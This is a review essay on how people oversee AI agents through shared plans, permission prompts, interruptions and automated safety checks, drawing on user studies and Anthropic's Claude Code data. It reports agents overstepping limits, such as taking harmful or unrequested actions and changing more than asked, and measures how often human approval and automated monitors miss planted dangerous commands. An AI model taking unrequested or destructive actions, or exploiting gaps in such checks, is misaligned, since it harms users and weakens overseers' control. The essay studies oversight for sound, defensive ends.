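The team also watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour each. Participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, listing the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and working out whether a family would save money with annual aquarium passes. The system scored 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Nine of the twelve found it easy to use, but only five said they would like to use it often. The study did not compare Magentic-UI with another system or measure whether it saved anyone time.

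People often edited the plan before it ran, usually to add their own preferences. Four participants said the agent followed plans faithfully, while three were disappointed that it did not take up their changes. One of these three complained that "it had a set idea of what it wanted to do". The paper's technical explanation is that each agent may take several actions within one step and, if something fails, can change its approach without going back to the Orchestrator. Accepting a plan therefore gives users less control than it appears to, because they approve the description of each step and the agent chooses the actions.

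Some participants wanted to return to a completed step, change it and run the task again from there, as Cocoa allows. Four wanted a third choice besides yes and no when the agent asked for approval. Three found it excessive to have to approve the new plan after requesting a change to it.

Participants could check the agent's work, but they did not always act on what they found. One saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website, said that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. Another got five appetizer recipes out of six and thought that was good enough, which is probably reasonable for a task like this.

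### When editing makes a plan worse

The largest of these experiments, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), tested whether people catch an agent's mistakes. The researchers gave 248 online participants six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The agent was built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model than those behind Cocoa and Magentic-UI. One group of participants could edit the agent's plan, a second could approve or correct each action as the agent carried it out, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was flawed and three for which it was correct.

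In one task with a flawed plan, the user wanted two currency transactions. The plan put both into a single step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped one transaction. In the groups that could edit the plan, 10% and 13% of participants got the right outcome, compared with none in the groups that couldn't. Even after a tutorial that explained the one-action rule, nearly everyone missed the problem or failed to fix it. On the other two flawed plans, editing did not raise quality.

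Letting people edit plans that were already correct did harm. In one task, the agent had to set an alarm for weekday mornings and move Thursday's to the evening. When people couldn't edit the plan, the agent got this right in 95% and 89% of cases, depending on whether they supervised its actions. When they could edit it, those rates fell to 75% and 82%.

Supervising the agent's actions helped in one task, a trip to Japan. The plan was fine, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, supervision raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. People can't spot such an error in the plan, because the agent makes it only while carrying the plan out. This is a good reason to combine co-planning with co-execution.

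Taking part in planning did not make people better at judging the plans, either. In the three tasks with flawed plans, at most 27% of people in any group, including those who could edit the plan, correctly judged whether it would work. Most people trusted plans that merely looked plausible. Taking part also increased their mental workload. These findings make it harder to interpret the many unedited steps in the Cocoa study as approval.

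These results conflict with Cocoa's less than they seem to. The participants in this experiment were working on other people's tasks and knew only what the instructions contained, so all they could do was check the plan for mistakes. Nora, by contrast, could add papers that the agent had never found, and the users of Magentic-UI could add their own preferences. Editing a plan seems to help most when the person knows something that the agent doesn't, and to work poorly for catching errors in the agent's logic. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove this, but it would explain why people liked editing plans in two of them and why their edits did harm in the third.

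### Which edits should the agent adopt?

When the user takes over Magentic-UI's browser, the agent waits. If both work at the same time, the agent has to interpret each of the user's actions. Son, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, using Figma, a design program in which an agent and a designer can work on the same canvas. In a first study, ten professional designers watched an agent build web pages piece by piece and wanted to join in at many points. But the agent couldn't tell its own changes from theirs. It sometimes reversed or misread their edits, and designers who had experienced this stopped intervening.

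The team then built a second version, CLEO, which records who changed what and revises its plan only when the designer's action conflicts with it or suggests a new direction. Twelve designers used it on two tasks. The next day, the researchers showed them recordings of their sessions and asked why they had acted as they did. The sessions contained 255 turns, each running from a request until the agent finished, and a designer could respond in several ways during one turn. Designers left the agent alone and did something else in 69.4% of turns, watched it in 70.2%, worked alongside it in 33.7%, gave it new spoken instructions in 26.7% and stopped it in 7.1%.

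The designers wanted the agent to respond differently depending on why they had made an edit. Sometimes they changed one element to show the agent what they meant, because adjusting the spacing was easier than describing it, and they wanted the agent to adopt the change and apply it elsewhere. Sometimes they completed a task that was still on the agent's list and wanted the agent to remove it from the list. At other times they copied a half-finished section to develop it separately, and wanted the agent to continue with the original and leave the copy alone.

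On the canvas, these acts can look the same. Moving a button may be a correction to one page or an instruction for all of them. Son and colleagues propose that agents infer the difference from which object the user changes and how it relates to the remaining plan. They have not tested how often such guesses would be right. Four of the designers wanted a more direct method, dragging the agent's figure on the screen. Putting it beside an element would mean "look at this", and moving it away would mean "work somewhere else". This takes one gesture and the agent doesn't have to guess, so it may well be better when a wrong guess would overwrite somebody's work.

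Designers also ignored the agent when their own task needed full concentration, and were more likely to join in when they had nothing else to do. Those who did not yet know what the agent could do tended to watch until it finished, even when they saw something they would otherwise have corrected. Others thought correcting it was too much trouble. An agent that learned from users' behaviour, as LookOut did, could easily mistake this lack of intervention for approval.

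The study describes what 12 people did and wanted. It did not compare their designs with designs made by taking turns, so it can't show that working at the same time produces better designs.

### Do stronger agents still need a shared plan?

Cocoa and Magentic-UI ran on models from 2024 and 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then. The highest score on GAIA's test questions reached 93.36% in June 2026, above the 92% that Mozannar and colleagues give for humans. The organisers have closed the leaderboard for the validation questions because it was "no longer informative".

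Newer models are only part of the reason. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) presents an agent design that solves 61.8% of the 165 validation questions with GPT-4o and 81.2% with the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The first figure is twice what Magentic-UI scored alone with GPT-4o, and ten points more than it scored with help from a simulated user who had notes on the solution. For questions like these, better engineering has raised accuracy more than the simulated user's help did.

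There is a strong case that shared planning was a temporary remedy for weak agents. The results of He and colleagues support it, since a better agent writes more plans that people can only make worse. So do the reasons designers gave for stepping in, which included a drop in the quality of the work (15.3% of turns), wanting to see results sooner (14.5%), and the agent misunderstanding the task (10.6%). A faster and more reliable agent would give them fewer such reasons. Designers also stepped in for reasons that had less to do with the agent's failings, because they were ready to refine details (9.8%) or because the unfinished work had given them an idea (4.3%). Son and colleagues accept that if an agent completed a whole request almost instantly, people might just review the finished result.

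The argument is weaker where the request leaves out something that only the user knows. An agent can't work out by reasoning which pick-up point the employee prefers, or which papers a collaborator once mentioned to Nora. A capable agent could ask or search old messages, but a plan also exposes assumptions that neither side had thought to raise. A finished result exposes them too, and checking it is better when the work is quick and easy to undo. A plan is worth reading when a wrong start would waste a lot of time or be hard to undo. Stronger agents take on longer tasks, where a wrong start can waste more time. Gulati and colleagues also found that supplying a missing goal late does little good.

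Higher scores also don't change which steps people want to keep for themselves. A researcher who reads the central papers to develop their own judgement gains nothing from an agent that reads them better. This supports letting people switch steps between user and agent, as Cocoa does, but it doesn't support reviewing every step the agent takes.

Companies have also built shared planning into products. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) tested a planning mode for a spreadsheet agent with 24 people. The mode changed how they exchanged information with the AI and improved their view of the collaboration. That improved view may determine whether people use the feature, but it doesn't mean their spreadsheets are better. The findings informed the Plan Mode that Microsoft added to Copilot in Excel. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also lets users reject a plan before work begins.

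Plan length may be the harder problem. On three of its four benchmarks, half of Magentic-UI's plans had no more than two steps, which anyone can check. Reviewing a plan for a day's work could take so long that users would accept it unread. Finer editing tools, such as those that *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) examines, make a long plan easier to change, but someone still has to find the step that needs changing. Mozannar and colleagues suggest marking the steps on which the agent needs feedback. If the agent marks them, it also chooses which of its assumptions the user will see.

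## AMBIPOM: whether finer control over a plan makes it better

Cocoa and Magentic-UI show a plan as a list, which becomes awkward when several agents work on different parts of it at once. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, by researchers at Penn State University and the company Megagon Labs, describes AMBIPOM, a prototype that draws the plan as a graph and offers more ways to change it. The researchers expected the extra controls to produce better plans, but in their user study the plans were slightly worse. A separate test on 1,150 damaged plans suggests one reason.

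### A plan drawn as a graph

One task in the study asked for the distance between the birthplaces of the basketball players who won the NBA's Sixth Man of the Year award in 1995 and 2023. AMBIPOM's planner, a language model, splits such a task into steps and gives each to one of four agents, which specialise in mathematics, code, web search and common sense. A plan might look like this:

| Step | Agent | Needs | Produces |
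|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the 1995 winner | Search | – | winner_1995 |
| 2. Find the 2023 winner | Search | – | winner_2023 |
| 3. Find the first birthplace | Search | winner_1995 | city_1995 |
| 4. Find the second birthplace | Search | winner_2023 | city_2023 |
| 5. Calculate the distance | Code | city_1995, city_2023 | distance_km |

On screen, each step is a box, and arrows show which steps use its results. Steps 1 and 2 don't depend on each other, but step 5 needs both cities, under exactly those names.

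A user can edit the graph by hand or describe the change in writing. Typing "1996" over "1995" in step 1 changes only that step, because no model is involved. Written feedback goes to the planner, which has to interpret it.

Written feedback can apply to the whole plan or only to steps that the user selects. For the whole plan, the planner reads the graph and the feedback and writes a new graph. For selected steps ("targeted feedback"), it receives only those steps and the names of what must go in and come out:

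new plan = rewritten part + all other steps unchanged

The designers withheld the rest of the plan on purpose, because irrelevant detail can make the planner break the required format.

Edits to the graph also come in two sizes. A single edit adds, deletes or changes one step or arrow, while a merge or split combines several edits. Merging steps 1 and 3 gives "Find where the 1995 winner was born". Splitting step 5 gives one step that looks up coordinates and another that calculates the distance. The user can work out the details or leave them to the planner. An earlier system, *AIPOM* (2025), combined chat with an editable graph, and AMBIPOM adds targeted feedback and these larger edits.

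### Thirteen people, two versions

The researchers recruited 13 people from within an American industrial research laboratory. Each did four tasks with the full prototype and four with a basic version, which only let them give written feedback on the whole plan or make single edits by hand. Each task came with a plan that could contain errors, and participants had to correct any errors and produce the answer.

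| Average | Basic version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Plan score (out of 3) | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Minutes per task | 8.16 | 8.26 |
| Rounds of editing and running | 3.62 | 3.40 |
| Individual operations | 29.8 | 45.4 |
| Mental effort of editing the graph (1–7) | 4.39 | 3.92 |

In the first row, users gave 37 correct answers out of 52 with the basic version and 33 out of 52 with the full version, a difference that could easily be chance. If every task is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26 percentage points worse with the full version to 10 points better. So the study gives no sign that the extra controls help, but it can't rule out a modest benefit. The plan score would have been unlikely to show one, because it only counts how many of up to three essential steps are present, and users of the basic version were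 already close to the maximum.

The benefits to participants were mostly in how the work felt. Editing the graph took less mental effort when merges and splits were available, and so did giving written feedback (3.15 against 4.00). The saving in rounds was small, about one round in every five tasks, and people performed 50% more operations. *DimSteer* (2026), which gives writers sliders for adjusting the style of a text, shows a similar gap between effort and control. Fourteen of its 16 participants found the sliders less effort than the comparison interface, but only nine found them more controllable.

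In AMBIPOM, automatic merging and splitting was associated with better plans than targeted feedback was. Participants chose their own tools, though, so they may have used targeted feedback on the harder problems. They also mixed methods. A typical sequence was to request a large change in writing, repair the details by hand and run the plan again. Nobody named manual editing as their favourite method, but people relied on it when they knew exactly what they wanted. One participant compared rewriting the whole plan to "rolling a dice".

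### Instructions without reasons

Participants sent the planner 178 written messages, and 169 of them were instructions, such as "split this step" or "connect these two steps". Only nine described what was wrong, and most of those came while a participant was tracking down an error.

An instruction is quick to write, but it can leave out what the user is trying to fix. If someone asks the planner to split step 5 when the real fault is a wrong year in step 2, the answer will still be wrong even if the planner splits the step perfectly. A comment such as "The distance looks far too short" would at least let the planner look for the cause. Because participants mostly gave instructions, there was little of the exchange of reasons that negotiation implies. They may have favored instructions partly because they all used language models at least daily and could think of a plan as a program.

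Participants also checked less as the sessions went on. Early on, many recalculated figures or inspected intermediate results, but later they tended to accept answers that looked plausible. The researchers attribute this to fatigue, which is reasonable for sessions of 70 to 171 minutes. The same worry applies to coding agents that ask for permission many times a day. The size of the decline is unknown because the researchers don't report the number of checks per task.

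The researchers also say that trust rose during the study, from 3.62 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. The difference doesn't measure a change in trust, because the first figure is about the accuracy of AI-generated information in general and the second is about AMBIPOM's automatic merges and splits.

People outside a research laboratory may use such controls much less. For *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Microsoft recruited 24 spreadsheet users through an online platform. Only ten changed the first plan, and only two edited it directly on screen, though 14 praised the ability to edit it. Their spreadsheets were about the same with and without the planning mode. They were far more willing to answer the agent's questions, and directly answered 88 of the 99. Asking users like these a good question may draw out more from them than giving them another editing tool.

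### Why a local correction can break the whole

To test the planner separately from its users, the AMBIPOM researchers made 1,150 damaged plans from 200 correct ones, using known changes such as deleting a step. For each damaged plan, they generated an instruction that described the exact repair, and the planner had to carry it out. They ran the repaired plans and checked the final answers only for the 250 plans that came from arithmetic problems.

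Besides whole-plan and targeted feedback, the AMBIPOM paper tested a version of targeted feedback in which the planner could read the rest of the plan but not change it. It also tested having the planner write a list of single edits, which the program applied in order. The percentages below show how many final answers were correct.

| Repair | Whole plan | Targeted | Targeted, rest visible | List of edits |
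|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a step | 86.0 | 12.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 |
| Reword a step | 86.0 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Change the agent | 86.0 | 80.0 | 72.0 | 86.0 |
| Merge consecutive steps | 86.0 | 85.7 | 90.0 | 37.0 |
| Merge parallel steps | 76.0 | 2.0 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| All repairs | 84.0 | 54.5 | 65.7 | 55.3 |

The 55.3% figure for lists of edits is too high because it excludes 53 of the 250 cases, in which the list contained an edit that the program couldn't apply. Counting those cases as wrong lowers the figure to about 44%. Each edit has to fit the plan as the earlier edits left it, so one early mistake can spoil the rest. However, a list of edits also gives users a record of exactly what changed.

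Targeted feedback fails almost entirely on two kinds of repair, and the basketball plan helps to explain why. Suppose step 4 is missing, and the user selects step 3 and asks for another step that finds the 2023 winner's birthplace. The planner receives only step 3, so it has no information about winner_2023. Even if it happens to use the right name, the selected part can output only city_1995. The second city therefore never reaches step 5, and the plan won't produce a distance even though the selected part can look sensible.

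Showing the planner the rest of the plan solves only the first of these problems. It raised success at adding a step from 12.8% to 37.8%, still far below the 86% for rewriting everything. Letting the planner also change the selected part's inputs and outputs lowered average success from 65.7% to 50.6% when it could see the whole plan, and from 54.5% to 18.7% when it couldn't. Outputting a second city doesn't help unless step 5 changes too, and renaming the first one would leave step 5 without an input it needs. Rewriting the whole plan works better because the planner can change both ends of an arrow together. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Local Edits, Global Ripples*, found the same difficulty when editing an agent's standing instructions: "edit locality does not imply effect locality".

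Targeted feedback did slightly better than a full rewrite at rewording a step, which is a local correction. In the public code, Megagon Labs' *AMBIPOM*, the example of targeted feedback is "Rephrase this node to specify the year." The overall averages depend on the benchmark's equal mix of five repairs, so the two methods would score about the same for users who mostly reword steps.

Targeted feedback is attractive because it can't disturb the rest of the plan, and in the main test it left every other step unchanged. But whole-plan feedback also left at least 97% of those steps unchanged for every type of repair. The participant who feared rolling the dice was probably too pessimistic about precise requests. The whole-plan instructions identified steps by number and stated the correct repair, which a real user may not know. The targeted instructions used phrases like "this step" instead of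 step numbers, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of scope.

A smaller test used 51 faulty plans that GPT-3.5 Turbo had produced by itself, with GPT-5.4 playing the user. Whole-plan feedback led to 20 correct answers, and targeted feedback led to one. GPT-5.4 had to both find the fault and describe the repair, and many of the plans had several connected faults. Stronger planners also left much less to repair. GPT-5-mini produced only five faulty plans for the same 200 questions.

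### When a full rewrite is the greater risk

Tests on computer code give similar results. In *AiXapply* (2026), the model DeepSeek-v3.2 made 91.6% of changes correctly when it wrote out the whole file, 74.9% when it specified passages to find and replace, and 56.0% when it wrote a diff, a compact record of changed lines. In *Diffs vs. Whole Files*, Andrejev (2026) trained two small models both to rewrite whole files and to change them through a series of edits. The rewritten files passed an automatic check 80% and 90% of the time, compared with 35% and 50% for the edited files. Editing was competitive when the task needed only a few edits in one place, which is similar to rewording a single step in AMBIPOM.

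Rewriting looks less safe over many rounds. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested models on editing documents from 52 professional fields. Even the strongest models of spring 2026 had damaged an average of 25% of the content after 20 interactions. AMBIPOM's benchmark tests only a single repair to a fairly small plan, so it can't show how much of a long plan would still be intact after a day of revisions.

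*Atomic Task Graph* (2026) argues for local repair on these grounds, since replanning everything may destroy parts the system has already checked. But its method follows the arrows from the failed step and also repairs the earlier steps that matter to the failure and the later ones that use the result. In the basketball example, that would include step 5. This seems a better way to choose which steps to repair than asking users, who know what looks wrong but may not know which other steps depend on it.

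AMBIPOM proposes showing users a preview of the steps and arrows a change would affect, with warnings about missing inputs. A user could then ask for a full rewrite and reject any changes they didn't want. They would still have to read the preview, though, and participants checked less as time went on, even within one session.

### What a better test would need

A study of thirteen people from one laboratory can show how users combine controls and that some stop checking, but not how common these habits are among people who have never seen a plan graph. Participants may also have rated their colleagues' prototype generously, so the lower effort ratings are less convincing than the lack of improvement in the plans.

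A study would need far more people to detect a real difference as small as the one between 71.2% and 63.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, it would need roughly 580 tasks with each version, or 145 people doing four tasks with each. That calculation treats tasks as independent, and a design that compares each person with themselves might need fewer.

The experiment on everyday tasks by He and colleagues, described in the previous section, is a good model. They calculated in advance that they needed 244 participants, and recruited 347 to allow for exclusions. They assigned people to conditions at random and paid a small bonus for good plans and correct results. Some of the starting plans were already correct, so they could also detect when editing did harm.

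A new test of AMBIPOM should also use a current model instead of GPT-4o and test targeted feedback separately from merging and splitting, since the first study introduced them together. Some tasks should depend on facts that only the user knows. Recording which results people inspect, and when, would show whether they checked less because they were tired or because the system had given them good reason to.

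## Claude Code: permission prompts, plans and interruptions in daily use

AMBIPOM's participants checked less as their sessions went on, and a programmer may work with a coding agent all day. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, reads and changes a software project's files and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic has published figures from hundreds of thousands of real sessions, so there is more evidence of how people use such controls in their own work than there was for the earlier designs. Most of this evidence comes from the company that sells the product, which is a weakness.

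### Five ways to step in

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to find out why a shop's order page is slow. In planning mode, the agent reads the code and proposes to store the prices and reuse them. The programmer rejects this plan because prices change every minute. The agent starts work on a better plan and asks for permission to run a command. Later it asks which of two databases to use. When it also begins to rewrite the checkout page, the programmer interrupts it. Afterwards the programmer adds a line to a settings file so that commands of a certain kind no longer need permission.

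| Control | When it applies | What the user decides | How long the decision lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan offered for approval | Before work starts | The approach | The current task |
| Permission prompt | Before one action | Whether the action may go ahead | Once, or longer with "don't ask again" |
| Question from the agent | When the agent is unsure | The point it raises | The current task |
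| Interruption | While the agent works | Whether to stop or redirect it | The current task |
| Rule in a settings file | In advance | Which actions need no prompt | Until someone changes it |

LookOut used one calculation to choose between acting, asking and waiting. In Claude Code, by contrast, the settings determine which actions trigger a permission prompt, and the model decides when to ask the user other questions.

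### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares new and experienced users. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions, so they had Claude classify them. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

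Anthropic concludes that experienced users shift from approving each action in advance to watching the agent and interrupting when something goes wrong. This makes sense, because someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one and has little need to interrupt.

Other explanations fit the same numbers. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and the default settings at the time pushed newcomers towards approving everything by hand. The figures on automatic approval also cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the time the study came out, a person had to start about five a day, and such heavy users may have wanted to supervise less from the beginning. A higher rate of interruption also doesn't show that people interrupted at the right moments.

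A better agent may also need fewer interruptions. Among Anthropic's staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### Who stops whom?

Users and Claude Code both stopped the work more often on harder tasks. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude categorize the reasons for these stops, using 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

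| Why the agent stopped | | Why the user interrupted | |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
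| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In nearly half of its stops, the agent needed the user to choose between approaches or clarify a request. Users most often interrupted because they knew something the agent didn't, and the studies of Cocoa and Magentic-UI suggest that editing a plan also helps most in that situation. Some users interrupted because they had already got what they needed, rather than to object.

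Anthropic found that the agent asks more often than users interrupt, but independent data show the opposite. *SWE-chat* (2026), by Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, draws on almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The samples differ, and the definitions may too. Anthropic's list of stops includes requests for passwords and test results, which another classifier might not count as clarification. For now it is safer to treat Anthropic's finding as specific to its sample.

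*SWE-chat* also found a lot of pushback that the table of five controls leaves out. After about 46% of prompts, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in their next message, roughly ten times the rate of interruptions. The exact share is uncertain because a model did the labelling and these users were early adopters, but only a very large error would close a tenfold gap. Users seem to dispute the agent's behavior mostly in ordinary conversation, after it has done something.

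### Why do people reject plans and approve prompts?

Anthropic published a second set of figures in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent offered for approval, but only 3% of permission prompts.

The gap may arise because a plan describes in ordinary sentences what the agent intends to do, while a permission prompt often contains a single line of code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the ways agents ask for approval, and rates plans and previews of file changes as the most informative and single commands as the least. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", a short command that looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the 290 reports the paper analyses, and automatic approval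 in 80.

Users may also see planning as their job and choosing commands as the agent's. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70% of the meaningful decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found a similar emphasis. Developers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

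The two percentages alone are not enough to conclude that people read plans and click through prompts, because most commands are harmless. Suppose that one in a thousand is dangerous. A user who read every prompt and caught every danger would refuse 0.1% of commands for that reason, and a user who read nothing would refuse none. A refusal rate of 3% is compatible with either kind of user, because most of the refusals must have other causes.

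The 39% figure is just as ambiguous, because rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes to it. Someone who sends a plan back twice over small details and then accepts it has rejected two plans out of three without any serious disagreement. Anthropic doesn't separate these revisions from rejections of plans that were wrong. Rejecting a plan also may not improve the result, since people in the experiment by He and colleagues often made correct plans worse. Selection probably affects the figure too, since many people who see a plan have asked for one, whereas permission prompts appear whether or not anyone wants them.

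### A planted command

To measure whether people pay attention to permission prompts, researchers need a prompt that people ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the text on the screen had changed.

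Testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic ran the same commands through an automated check that reviews each action before the agent takes it and blocks those it classifies as risky. The check blocked 89% of the commands, regardless of session length.

Anthropic reports how often the two disagreed, so the full comparison can be worked out:

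| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

In this test, people refused only six of the 116 commands that the software's check missed, or about 5%. Having both review every command would have stopped 89.6% instead of 89.0%, but people would have had to answer all those prompts.

This is usually called approval fatigue, meaning that people who answer many requests stop paying attention to them. The fall from 17% to 5% appears to measure it directly, though some of the decline could come from differences between testers. Testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random.

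Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is higher. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

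Developers who review an agent's code carefully also don't seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest. That difference could be chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who hadn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers allowed for how much they used agents.

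### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a destructive command threatened no code that they cared about. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of developers said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester who approved the planted command may have thought, correctly, that it could do no harm. The low figure may therefore exaggerate how careless people are with their own projects.

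The comparison also leaves out safe commands blocked by mistake. A check that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones, but it would also prevent any work from getting done. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, contained a block, but doesn't say how many of those blocks were wrong.

Anthropic's data from real use, like the test, favor the automated check. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users chose the mode themselves, and a model graded the harm. The sample also includes only flagged sessions, so it can't show the rate of harm in ordinary ones.

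An independent experiment found people much more alert. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those asked to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions. They saw plain descriptions with the amounts and recipients, and answered only 18 prompts. More than a third of the prompts involved unrequested actions, which gave participants good reason to keep looking for problems. The unrequested actions were also milder, and some may have been welcome. For example, 88% of those approving actions individually let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

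For a second group in the same experiment, a model handled the actions it judged safe and passed the rest to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. Users still blocked only 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no better than the group that saw every action. The check in Anthropic's test scored 89%. Its advantage comes partly from better detection and partly from blocking actions without needing anyone's approval.

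### Standing rules and the new default

By the summer of 2026, many users had stopped approving commands one at a time. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands (text instructions to the computer) to run without approval. It counts 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% whose rules were nearly as broad, because they let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

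Rules that people set with more care can still let unrequested actions through. A third group in Yan's experiment set one rule each for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 81% of these rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. They blocked about 40% of all unrequested actions, a smaller share than people who reviewed each action individually, yet felt no less in control. Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment had ended, so this comparison is slightly weaker evidence than a fully randomized one.

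Narrower permissions could help. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that offers choices such as allowing searches within one folder, and asks again when the agent wants to look elsewhere. In the study, 16 participants gave these limited lasting permissions 3.5 times as often as they gave unlimited ones in the ordinary interface. All 16 trusted the system more than having a model decide. The study is small and was run by the system's designers, but it suggests that people grant sweeping permissions partly because the ordinary prompt has no limited lasting option.

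Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Users can still switch back to approving each action, and administrators can set the mode for a whole company. While the check is on, Claude Code ignores any of the user's allow-rules that are broad enough to let any program run.

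The programmer Simon Willison, a frequent critic of the security of such agents, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that confirmation fatigue is real and that the automated check is better than constant requests for approval. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He would prefer to run agents without access to anything they could badly damage, which would protect users whether or not they read prompts.

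On this evidence, the new default is defensible. Permission prompts gave users a veto they seldom used well, and replacing it with a check that works most of the time is probably an improvement in safety. But the check does little to address the disagreements developers have most often. It screens for actions that are destructive, irreversible or reach outside the user's environment, while an agent that misunderstands the task can spend an hour on safe edits. Prompts sometimes revealed such a misunderstanding by accident, when a user saw an unfamiliar file name and wondered why the agent needed it. With fewer prompts, users have to notice misunderstandings from the plan, the agent's questions or the finished work.

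### Making approval harder on purpose

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents wears down the skills it requires. To help supervisors stay attentive, they want developers to build in "strategic points of friction", where the interface deliberately slows the user down, and employers to rotate supervisors and train them to recognise fatigue. The position paper draws on older research about automation and doesn't test these proposals.

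Extra clicks alone are unlikely to be enough, because making people look for longer helps little if they are looking in the wrong place. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a fault the available checks didn't reveal. Participants often missed these faults while feeling very confident. They looked at the work, but with generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and some misread evidence of the fault when they had it. They readily noticed faults that made the checks fail visibly.

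*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) measured the effects of making a chatbot harder to use. Its 24 participants wrote short texts with an ordinary chatbot, with no chatbot, and with six versions that added friction. One version required prompts of at least 20 words, another hid its reply after 15 seconds, and a third answered only with questions. All six made people feel that the text was more their own, and most improved their memory of it. With the questioning chatbot, the average score for recalling their text rose from 0.38 to 0.78 out of 1.

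All six also took longer on average than writing without AI, which removes one of the main reasons to use it. Some participants got around the obstacles, including one who reached the 20-word minimum by typing strings of repeated letters. The study used writing tasks, and Chen and Gero didn't measure whether friction helps people catch mistakes, so it isn't evidence that friction would make anyone refuse a dangerous command.

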